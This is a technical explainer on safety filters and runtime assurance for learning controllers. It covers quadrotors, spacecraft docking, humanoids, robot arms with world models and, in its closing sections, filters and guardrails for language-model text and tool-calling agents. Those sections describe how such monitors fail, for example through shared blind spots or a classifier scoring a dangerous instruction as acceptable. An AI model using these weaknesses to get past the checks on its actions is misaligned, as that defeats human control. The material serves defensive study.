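Adding the filter after training is simplest, but it can reduce performance because the policy has learned to control a machine that responds differently. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this loss on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its permitted area. A policy trained with neither a filter nor penalties scored 222 out of 250 points on its own, but only 200 with a filter, which repeatedly blocked its attempts to break the limits.

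A policy trained with the filter in place learns how the filtered machine responds. The filter also protects the machine during training. Removing the filter after training saves computation but gives up the safety guarantee.

### Which action the learner records

After each step, a reinforcement learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. With a filter in the loop, the stored action could be either the one the policy proposed or the one the filter let through. For example, when the car is 2 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, the CBF filter with α(h) = h allows accelerations up to 0.5. If the policy proposes 1, the car accelerates at 0.5. If the algorithm stores 1, it treats the filter as part of the car and learns that full throttle has only a mild effect in this state. If it stores 0.5, it accurately records how the car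 moves, but for an action the policy did not choose.

On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from the current policy's choices. They make each recorded action more or less probable depending on how well it turned out, and the calculation assumes that the policy chose that action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore say that these algorithms must store the action the policy proposed, rather than the filter's correction. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from another controller's actions, so they can store either one. Storing the corrected action treats the filter as an expert to imitate.

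Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, compared policies trained on a record of their own proposed actions with policies trained on a record of the corrected actions. They trained 880 policies, with ten random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm, filter and training set-up. In a two-dimensional version of the spacecraft docking task with a switching monitor in place, PPO policies docked in 85% of trials if they had stored their own proposals, but never docked if they had stored the corrected actions. On an inverted pendulum, PPO policies trained on corrected actions failed after an average of 65 of 200 steps once the monitor was off. SAC learned the pendulum task well with either record.

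### Masking, replacement and projection

The record matters less if the policy can only choose safe actions. In masking, the filter works out which actions are safe before the policy chooses. Suppose the car has five throttle settings, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In the state above, the filter sets the probability of full throttle to zero and scales up the other four probabilities so that they add up to 1. The car then always carries out the action the policy chose. Hamilton and colleagues call this preemptive shielding.

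Masking is harder when actions are continuous, because the filter has to determine the whole set of safe actions instead of testing one proposal. It can then map the full range of actions onto the safe range. For the car, the formula −1 + 0.75(u + 1) maps the range from −1 to 1 onto −1 to 0.5. Different proposals still lead to different actions, but the filter now changes safe proposals too. For example, a proposal to coast becomes braking at a quarter of full force.

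Replacement swaps an unsafe proposed action for one from another source, usually a backup controller, as a switching monitor does. Projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one, as a CBF filter does. Both methods need to intervene only when the proposed action is unsafe.

Some researchers use "shield" for any of these mechanisms, but Oh and colleagues reserve the word for filters computed on a model with finitely many states. Suppose a car moves in whole metres, has a top speed of 3 metres per step, and can change its speed by at most 1 before each move. A program can compute a shield for it as follows:

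1. Mark every state in which the car has passed the wall.
2. Mark every state in which all available actions lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new states are marked, then store the safe actions for each remaining state.

At speed 3 with 1 metre left, the car can only slow to 2 and passes the wall, so the program marks this state in the first round. At the same speed with 2 metres left, the car reaches the wall at speed 2 and passes it on the next move, so the program marks that state in the second round. The program marks no new states in the third round.

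This is the same backward calculation used in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a grid, and the number of states grows just as steeply with the number of variables. The shield is exact for the finite model, but to apply the guarantee to a real machine, engineers must also show that the model covers everything the machine can do within and between the model's cells.

### When many proposals lead to one action

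Projection creates a problem for learning. In the state above, the filter turns every proposal between 0.5 and 1 into 0.5, so they all lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It also happens with several actuators. The filter for the point robot at (3, 2) turned a proposed velocity of (−3, −2) into (−2, 0), and it would also turn (−2.5, −1) and (−4, −4) into (−2, 0).

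Many algorithms train two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts the return from each action. They adjust the actor in the direction that increases the critic's prediction. If all proposals beyond the limit bring the same return, an accurate critic has zero slope there. Suppose the best acceleration for the car is 0.2 and the policy proposes 1. The slope at 1 is zero, so it does not move the policy towards 0.2. The policy may keep proposing full throttle, and the car will then keep accelerating at 0.5.

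#### Safeguarding the policy or the environment

Markgraf and colleagues' 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* compares two ways to connect a projection filter to the learner. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the algorithm receives only the outcome of each proposed action. The other treats the filter as the policy's last layer. The algorithm then calculates how the corrected action depends on the proposed one and uses this when updating the network.

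Markgraf and colleagues proved that both approaches have the same best achievable return. For some algorithms that use a random policy and a critic that rates states instead of actions, even the individual updates are identical. The approaches differ when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always proposes the same action in the same state.

If the filter is part of the policy, the update passes through the derivative of the projection. For a single linear constraint with a unit vector n at right angles to its boundary, this derivative is

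I − nnᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by it removes the whole component of the update along n, which is the direction that would bring the proposal back to the safe side. The car has only one action, so nothing is left of the update while the filter is active. If the filter is part of the environment, the update depends on the critic instead. A real critic is an approximation and is rarely perfectly flat, so it may still provide some signal.

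Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues supported this prediction. They compared the two approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy management, using TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies. The approaches performed about equally on the pendulum, but treating the filter as part of the environment clearly worked better on the other three tasks, where several training runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

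#### A penalty on corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action:

w‖u_des − u_act‖²

where w sets the strength. If the filter reduces the car's proposal from 1 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.25w. A proposal of 0.6 costs only 0.01w, so the critic now slopes towards the safe range. Unlike a penalty for violations, a penalty on corrections gives a signal every time the policy proposes an unsafe action, and its size reflects how far the action was from a safe one.

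In theory, this penalty does not change the best behaviour, because a policy can always propose the corrected action itself, which has the same effect and incurs no penalty. But a policy that chooses partly at random cannot stay exactly at the edge of the safe range without some corrections, so the penalty pushes it further inside. This may be why penalties slightly reduced performance in the navigation task when Markgraf and colleagues used such a policy, since the best route there runs close to the obstacles. On the pendulum, high values of the penalty strength w sometimes reduced performance considerably.

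A penalty in the reward does not help if the filter is the last layer of the policy, because the update still passes through the projection's derivative. One solution adds the size of the correction directly to the policy's loss, but this brings the proposed action only to the edge of the safe range and ignores later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues instead trained a second critic to predict all future corrections. With the better of these two solutions, the filter-in-policy approach matched or beat the penalised alternative on every task with TD3, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

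### Can a filtered policy still learn the best safe behaviour?

Researchers have often assumed that a filter limits what a policy can achieve, because it prevents the policy from exploring freely. Oh and colleagues proved that this need not be so. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter. Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions that are certain to keep the machine inside the viability kernel from state s. A filter φ is perfect if it meets two conditions:

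- Its output is always in A_safe(s).
- It leaves every action in A_safe(s) unchanged.

The theorem has three parts. First, a machine that starts in the kernel never leaves it during training, whatever the algorithm does. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges behind the filter. Third, if the learned policy comes within ε of the best return possible behind the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any always-safe policy can achieve.

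#### The proof

The safety proof uses the same induction as the proof for switching monitors. Existing convergence proofs apply because the filtered machine still has fixed rules and bounded rewards.

The third part compares two equations. Behind the filter, the best achievable return V(s) from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]}

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state that follows the filtered action φ(s, a). As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. It never produces an unsafe action, and it produces every safe action at least once, when the policy proposes that action. The equation is therefore the same as

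V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]}

where s′ now follows a itself. This is the equation for the best policy among those that are always safe. Because γ is less than 1, it has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal. The learned policy also earns the same return in filtered training as it does on the real machine with the same filter, because the machine carries out the same actions in both cases.

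#### Testing the assumptions

Most real filters also block some safe actions. The argument still works for these stricter filters if A_safe(s) is replaced by the set of actions that the filter can output. The policy can then learn the best behaviour that the filter permits, but it cannot recover any performance lost because the filter blocks safe actions. In the earlier example with α(h) = 0.25h, the car took 11 seconds to get from 10 metres to half a metre from the wall. Training cannot shorten this, because the car was already moving as fast as the filter allowed.

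The theorem also requires a safe action to keep the machine in the kernel under every possible outcome, however unlikely. If disturbances have no upper limit, the kernel may be empty. Every training episode must also start inside the kernel. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues met this requirement by picking random starting states until their predictive filter found a valid plan from one.

The filter must also stay the same throughout training and depend only on the state and the proposal. A latched monitor's output also depends on which controller is in charge, so engineers need to include that information in the state. A filter that improves during training is harder to handle. Eisele and colleagues alternate between learning a model of the machine, a filter and a policy. Their filter is a network that outputs a dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable actions, and its training discourages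 blocking more actions than necessary. When new data change the filter, they retrain the policy from scratch.

The theorem describes what happens once training has converged, not how long convergence takes or whether a neural network converges at all. Action aliasing is therefore compatible with the theorem, since a flat critic can keep a policy from reaching an optimum that the filter still permits.

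#### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium with a simulated two-wheeled car. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a square boundary. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a boundary. They compared four training methods, with five random seeds each:

| Training method | Violations during training | Final return |
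|---|---|---|
| SAC behind a filter that simulates a backup run | none in either task | as high as any on the goal task, highest on the circle |
| SAC behind a filter that uses a learned value function | some, but fewer than without a filter | as high as any on the goal task, similar to plain SAC on the circle |
| Plain SAC, where a violation ends the episode | most on the circle, second most on the goal task | similar to the value-based filter |
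| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | most on the goal task, second most on the circle | much lower within the same number of steps |

With a much longer training run, CPO matched the other methods on the goal task. On the circle task, it reached about the same level as plain SAC.

The two filters illustrate the value of checking a backup plan before relying on it. Both used the same kind of learned backup policy. One filter depended on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and errors in this estimate led to violations. The other simulated up to 100 steps of the backup policy and accepted a proposed action only if the car came almost to a halt without breaking a limit.

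On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also made learning faster. The reward there encourages high speed near the boundary, so an unfiltered policy often hits it. On the goal task, the shortest route is often free of obstacles, and the filter saved little training time.

The violation counts exclude any violations during the backup policy's earlier training, which needed 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policies. Plain SAC had no explicit penalty for violations, so the tests do not show how a well-tuned penalty would have performed.

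### What happens when the filter is removed

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL so that a policy could work without the filter after training. During training, the method filters each proposed action and adds a two-part penalty. One part grows with how far the proposed action falls short of the barrier condition, and the other grows with the size of the correction.

They tested it on a robot that moves in a plane and has to reach a goal among obstacles. The positions of the start, the goal and the obstacles varied at random. All the policies also received a small penalty for each collision, including the one from plain training. The table gives the share of 1,000 random environments in which the robot reached its goal:

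| Training | With the filter in use | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter alone | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty alone | – | 91.9% |
| Plain training | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the policy trained without one. During training, the filter had corrected the first policy's course whenever it headed for an obstacle, so training did little to teach it to steer around obstacles itself. The policy trained without a filter had collided with obstacles and been penalised for it.

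Adding the penalty mostly solved this problem, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Without the filter, the combined method was only 0.8 percentage points better than the penalty alone, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of this size. The gap was wider when the researchers randomly disturbed the robot's motion, with the combined method at 91.7% and the penalty alone at 87.6%. Training with the filter also converged faster than training with the penalty alone and avoided violations along the way.

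#### The humanoid trials

Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and tested them on the real robot without a filter. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier function was the distance to the nearest obstacle. For stairs, it was the distance between the robot's moving foot and the front of the next step.

The robot changed its velocity to avoid obstacles even when an operator's command would have led to a collision. It also climbed several kinds of stairs indoors and outdoors, including steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without CBF-RL. The paper gives no success rates for these trials, so they show that the policy can work on hardware but not how reliably.

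One reason to leave out the filter is that it needs information the robot may not have. The simulator provides the exact position of each step, but the real robot climbed the stairs without any sensor that could see them, relying on measurements of its own joints and motion. A filter could not have computed the distance to the next step, while the policy could still apply what it had learned in training.

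Limited computing power is a weaker reason to drop the filter here, because it solves its problem with a short formula that takes very little time. Where the robot can measure the distance to an obstacle, as it did with a camera in the avoidance trials, keeping the filter would add a check that the policy alone cannot provide.

#### How common is dependence?

Other studies also found policies that relied on their filter, but the extent varied widely. Hamilton and colleagues used a small fixed penalty for each intervention, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the squared size of the correction. The table shows PPO policies that trained behind a filter:

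| Task and measure | Penalty for corrections | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, success | none | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions, success | none | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, success | fixed | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, success | none | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, success | fixed | 89% | 92% |
| Drone flight, points out of 250 | weak (weight 0.1) | 213 | 11 |
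| Drone flight, points out of 250 | medium (weight 1) | 214 | 31 |
| Drone flight, points out of 250 | strong (weight 10) | 211 | 211 |

The pendulum and docking policies in this table were trained with a monitor that simulated backup runs. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence on the filter also varied between random seeds, even with the same training set-up. They concluded that training with a filter in place always carries a risk of dependence and that a penalty reduces it.

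A policy can also complete its task without the filter and still be unsafe. Docking policies trained without a penalty, but with a monitor that used a formula for the safe set, succeeded in 85% of trials with the monitor and 83% without it. Without the monitor, however, they broke a speed limit in about two thirds of their steps. Policies trained with the penalty broke a limit in about 1 step out of 565. The drone policy with the strong penalty scored as well on average without its filter as with it, but its results varied much more without the filter, and it still broke some limits.

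### Filters and penalties compared

The studies agree that a filter greatly reduces violations during training. They disagree about whether it also produces a better policy.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons. They trained five drone policies for each method and tested all of them with the filter on:

| | No filter or penalty | Best penalty for violations | Filter and penalty for corrections |
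|---|---|---|---|
| Final score out of 250 | 200 | 210 | 214 |
| Training steps in violation | 83% | 67% | 0.22% |
| Time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms |

The few remaining violations with the filter occurred because it used slack when it could find no valid plan. Its 4-point advantage over the best penalty is small compared with the spread of about 14 points within each group. Filtered training needed 2.5 times fewer steps than plain training to pass 200 points, but each step took five times as long, so it used about twice the computing time. Needing fewer steps is worth the extra computation if every step runs on real hardware, but less so in a fast simulator.

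On real Crazyflie drones, policies trained in simulation scored 264 out of 375 without a penalty, 312 with a penalty for violations, and 316 with the filter and the penalty for corrections. Again, a penalty alone gave most of the improvement. It also gave smoother flight than the filtered training that scored highest.

Hamilton and colleagues were less favourable to filters, finding that policies trained with a violation penalty and no filter were consistently among the best across all their experiments. They recommend training with a filter and a penalty only when the machine must stay safe during training. But they judged the policies with the filter off, which disadvantages any policy that depends on it. An engineer who plans to keep the filter would care more about the results with it on.

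Results were mixed even when the policies were tested with the filter off. In two-dimensional docking with PPO, policies trained with a penalty alone succeeded in 68% of trials. Adding a monitor with a formula for the safe set during training raised this to 89%, while the monitor that simulated backup runs gave only 46%. With SAC, almost no policy learned to dock in two dimensions, with or without a filter. The researchers had taken the reward values from a version designed for PPO, so the SAC results are weak evidence of how filters affect it.

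They also found switching monitors were better for training than filters that correct actions gradually. A switching monitor intervenes later, so the policy can try more actions and learn from more varied data. Gradual filters led to successful docking earlier, but the policies needed more training to reach a high return. This is a reason to choose the training filter separately from the deployment filter, although the theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes the two are the same.

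*Learning When to Act (2026)* found a larger benefit from runtime assurance. Its policies choose an action and how long to hold it before the next update, and longer intervals reduce communication. Removing both the filter and its penalty shortened the average interval from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cart-pole and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds on a quadrotor. Because the test removed both at once, it cannot separate their effects.

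Some of the reported advantages may come from unequal test conditions. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning methods and found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the comparisons were fair. In some studies, only the safe method started its episodes from favourable states. In others, the researchers tuned only the safe method, or forced the ordinary policy to keep learning after a crash that no real machine could recover from.

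The drone comparison has a similar weakness. The filtered policies started every training episode from a state the filter had confirmed as safe, while the policies with ordinary penalties could start from states where a violation was already unavoidable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested safe starting states separately and found that they considerably improved learning speed and final score. Part of the filter's apparent advantage therefore comes from where the episodes began, and engineers could give the same starting states to a policy trained with penalties alone.

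## Filters for controllers that work from images or language

Every filter described so far needs a state, a model of what an action does to that state, and a limit written as a function. A controller that works from camera images may offer none of these. Suppose a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets. No sensor measures where the sweets lie, no practical equation describes how the bag folds, and nobody can write a formula for "about to spill". Engineers therefore use substitutes:

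| What the filter protects | State | Effect of an action | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a world model | numbers that a network computes from images | learned prediction | classifier trained on labelled images |
| Robot arm that follows written instructions | measured hand position, and an obstacle shape fitted to camera data | simple equations of motion | distance between two shapes |
| Language model writing text | the text so far | one more token, known exactly | score from a classifier |
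| Language model using tools | the text, plus accounts, files or machines | whatever the tool does | a written rule or a learned score |

### Learning a safe set inside a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. Its encoder condenses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from z and an action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used these predictions in place of equations of motion. They built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles:

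1. They recorded 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 were random motions, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were spills, and trained the world model on them.
2. They labelled by hand the images in which sweets had visibly spilled. A classifier ℓ(z) learned to output a negative number for these and a positive one for the rest.
3. They trained a safety value V and a safety policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model.
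4. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If V exceeds a threshold there, the action passes. Otherwise, the robot carries out the safety policy's action.

The third step uses a discounted version of the Hamilton–Jacobi update:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next state and γ is slightly below 1. The policy practises on predicted scenes, so this step needs no further spills on the real table.

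The value function gives an earlier warning than the classifier. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to tilt but not topple. In one run, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks had begun to tip and the arm could no longer keep them from falling.

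To measure how much working from images reduces performance, the team also simulated a car for which they could compute the exact safe set. They tested 250 starting states from which the car could still avoid an obstacle. The image-based safety policy avoided it from 240 of them, and a policy trained in the same way on the true state avoided it from 246.

On the real robot, a policy that had learned a bad grasp spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, only a single sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy. It also slowed or overrode a human operator who moved the bag dangerously.

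The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar, but the predictions of how they move were wrong. They state that the method has no formal assurance because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors.

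The limit is also fixed once training ends. *AnySafe* (2025) trains the filter on many possible limits, so a user can set a new one at run time by supplying an image of the failure to avoid.

#### Correcting instead of switching

A switching filter can prevent spills by never letting the robot lift the bag of sweets. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct actions gradually instead, but found existing value functions unsuitable. Because a classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed", the value function V is almost flat until just before a failure, so the filter can't use it to rank actions. V was also inaccurate for ordinary task actions because it was trained mainly on data from the cautious safety policy.

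The classifier was trained with a penalty on steep slopes, and V was trained on a mixture of cautious and task-oriented behaviour. The resulting condition is not linear in the action, so the filter cannot choose an action by solving a quadratic program. Instead, it scores up to 7,600 sampled actions in about 10 milliseconds and picks the acceptable one most similar to the proposed action.

They ran each version 60 times on the Skittles task, 20 times from each of three starting positions:

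| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual correction | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Runs that would have spilled without a filter all stalled under the switching filter, but most of them succeeded under gradual correction. Even with no spills in 60 runs, the true spill rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence.

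### When the world model is wrong or incomplete

If a world model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, a value function trained on its predictions will make the same mistake. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) guards against this as Eisele and colleagues do, by avoiding states where several prediction networks disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed how this defence can fail. In their simulation, a car drove into a slippery zone that raised its speed by half and did not appear in the training data. The networks agreed on the same wrong prediction, and the car crashed.

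Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next images. Recent errors set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest value of V within that distance of the prediction. It therefore becomes more cautious as soon as the predictions stop matching the images.

This was tested in 480 runs on a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded motions, half of which would have missed. When the images reached the world model about 0.7 seconds late, the best alternative filter rescued only half as many of the failing runs.

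The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings used on the robot, it gives at least a 75% probability that the error stays within the radius in at least 55% of steps, minus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal therefore claim no formal safety guarantee.

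#### Hazards that the encoder discards

A world model can also predict its latent state perfectly while the robot heads for a failure. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a two-variable system in which the encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂. x₁ stays at 0, x₂ grows according to ẋ₂ = x₂, and the system is safe as long as h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is non-negative. The system stays safe forever if x₂ starts at 0, but becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds if x₂ starts at 0.01.

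Both runs have the same latent state and actions, so a monitor that uses only these cannot tell the runs apart. Comparing predictions with observations does not help, because the prediction error is zero. The only remedy is to change what information the encoder keeps.

The paper also proves a positive result. If the discarded variables settle down by themselves, a barrier function on the latent state can still protect the real system:

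h(x) ≥ −(σ + D)

Here σ covers the world model's prediction error, and D is the largest drop in true safety between a reference state and any other state with the same latent state. A designer who can bound both can build them into the barrier as a margin. Bounding D is difficult for a camera-based robot because D depends on the true state, which nobody measures.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested how much an encoder discards in practice. A planner steered a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images but did not affect the ball's measured position and speed. When the filter rejected an action, the ball braked.

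They compared three encoders for the filter and used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold, so that a new hazardous action would pass with a probability of at most 2%:

| Encoder used by the filter | Hazardous actions accepted | Of those caused by the block | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Same design, trained on safety labels too | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
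| Separate, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the one that used the planner's encoder accepted about one in seven of the hazards caused by the block. The encoder had discarded information about the block because it helped little in predicting the next latent state. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. The filter with a separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%.

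The 2% bound is proved, but it applies to each hazardous proposal separately. If a planner makes 50 of them in independent situations, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. The proof also assumes that these proposals resemble the calibration data, which came from random actions and not from the planner. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model.

### A barrier around a robot's hand

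A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", directly into arm movements. Filters for these models can keep much more of the classical method, because the robot's joint sensors measure where its hand is. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a CBF filter to such a model, π0.5, without retraining it:

1. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the most critical obstacle, for example a red milk carton.
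2. An object detector finds the obstacle in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface.
3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around these points. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
4. A quadratic program makes the smallest change to the commanded motion that meets the barrier condition, where h is the distance between the ellipsoids.

Learned models decide which object counts as the obstacle, but h is then computed by ordinary geometry. The filter assumes that the hand follows velocity commands immediately, as the Robotarium's filter does for its wheeled robots. With α(h) = 10h, it slows a hand approaching at 0.2 metres per second only over the last 2 centimetres, so even small errors in the obstacle's shape matter.

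Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both, but their software does not ensure that they do. To remove stray measurements, it discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre before fitting the ellipsoid, and some of these may belong to the obstacle. The team attributes the remaining collisions mainly to errors of this kind and to choosing or locating the wrong object. Some also occurred because the filter protected only the hand, not the rest of the arm.

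Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the design with five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm. The software also tracks the obstacle as it moves. The results of both studies, all with versions of π0.5, are:

| Test | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 1,600 simulated episodes | collision | 83% | 31% |
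| | task completed | 58% | 68% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, simulated moving obstacles | collision | 66% | 27% |
| | task completed without collision | 29% | 50% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, real arm | touched the obstacle | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

In the first study, the filter improved task success as well as safety, because without it the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm needed. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusual heights, from which it may not be able to resume the task. Success also fell in several of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, for example from 65% to 58% when the obstacle moved 15 centimetres away.

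Agarwal and Raghunathan call the reduction in collisions an empirical result, not a guarantee. The tracker updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, and the barrier condition does not account for the obstacle's movement between updates, which can exceed a centimetre. If the quadratic program has no solution, the filter finds no safe correction, and the software logs the problem and carries out the model's original action. The arm is then unprotected because there is no backup controller.

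### Barriers for text and tool calls

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and draws one. If we treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, the effect of an action is known exactly, because the new state is the old text with one token added. A filter also needs the barrier function h, which is missing here.

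Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, took h from a classifier that scores how acceptable a text is. Their filter checks candidate tokens against a barrier condition and blocks those that would lower the score too fast. Suppose the condition is the discrete-time one with η = 0.5, and the text "The service was" has a score of 0.6. The next score must then be at least 0.3:

| Next token | Probability | Score afterwards | Probability after filtering |
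|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 50% | 0.1 | 0% |
| fine | 30% | 0.7 | 60% |
| quick | 20% | 0.8 | 40% |

The filter blocks "slow" even though its score is still positive, as a CBF filter brakes a car before it reaches the edge of the safe set. Scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion is also the smallest correction to the original distribution that excludes the blocked token, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

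If the filter can always end the text, an acceptable action always exists, and the induction used for switching monitors proves that the classifier's score never becomes negative. This does not prove that the text is harmless, which depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier gives a dangerous instruction a good score, the filter lets the instruction through at every step.

#### When the model acts

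An agent is a language model that calls tools, for example to place an order or control a machine. The usual guardrail refuses any request or tool call that it classifies as harmful, but refusing is not always safe, since an agent that is driving a car, for instance, cannot simply stop responding.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore treat an agent's safety as a control problem. They used reinforcement learning to train a guardrail that predicts whether an action will lead to a failure later and replaces a risky action with one that leads back to safety. In simulated driving and e-commerce, it steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy. As with the latent filters for robots, the evidence is a measured failure rate, and it comes from simulations.

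The filter can give stronger guarantees if it can read the relevant quantity and calculate how a call would change it. Suppose a purchasing agent has an account with 1,000 euros and must always leave at least 200. Then h is the balance minus 200, which is 800 at the start. With η = 0.25, h must be at least 600 after the next call, so the filter cuts an order of 300 euros to 200. If all spending passes through the filter and the balance accounts for orders not yet charged, the balance can never fall below 200 euros, whatever the language model outputs. No comparable calculation exists for a limit such as "do not mislead the customer".

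GURU, a commercial system described by Grosvenor and colleagues, follows this approach for engineering software. Language models translate a person's request into records with defined types and units, a rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the workflow raised the share of aircraft flow simulations that ran successfully from under 1% to 74%. This shows that the checks are compatible with useful work, but it doesn't measure how often they would stop a dangerous action.

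### Does this count as runtime assurance?

The case for the name is that each of these systems has a separate mechanism that checks an action before the machine carries it out and can change it. The mechanism does not depend on how the controller works, which is why one latent filter could keep two trained policies and a human operator from spilling the same bag. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that engineers control a system only if something outside the model can block its actions, and that telling the model to be careful is not enough.

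The objection to these filters is that the Simplex architecture requires verified safety mechanisms, and engineers cannot verify many of these. In the latent filters for manipulation, the monitor, the backup policy and the world model are all neural networks, and nobody has proved that the set they treat as safe is forward invariant on the real robot. Storing a checked backup plan does not solve this, because the check relies on the same world model.

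A learned monitor may also make the same mistakes as the controller. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that when parts of a system share representations and training data, they can all fail at once. Grosvenor and colleagues raise the same objection to using a second language model as a judge, since it often has similar training and blind spots. In the maze experiment, the filter that shared the planner's encoder accepted five times as many of the block's hazards as the filter with its own encoder.

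Designers can choose whether to make a filter independent of the model it checks, and some give up that independence for convenience. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) presents a filter for robot arms guided by the vision-language-action model's own attention, meaning the parts of the input the model gives most weight. If the model overlooks a glass, the filter may overlook it too. Depth cameras and joint sensors do not have this weakness, but the filters that use them still depend on a learned model to pick out the obstacle.

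The term "runtime assurance" fits the purchasing filter, because an engineer can completely verify its limit and backup action. It only partly fits the robot-arm filters, because their proofs cover only what happens after a learned model has found the obstacle. The latent filters and learned guardrails have the same architecture, but engineers should judge them as they would a trained policy, by failure rates measured under the machine's operating conditions.
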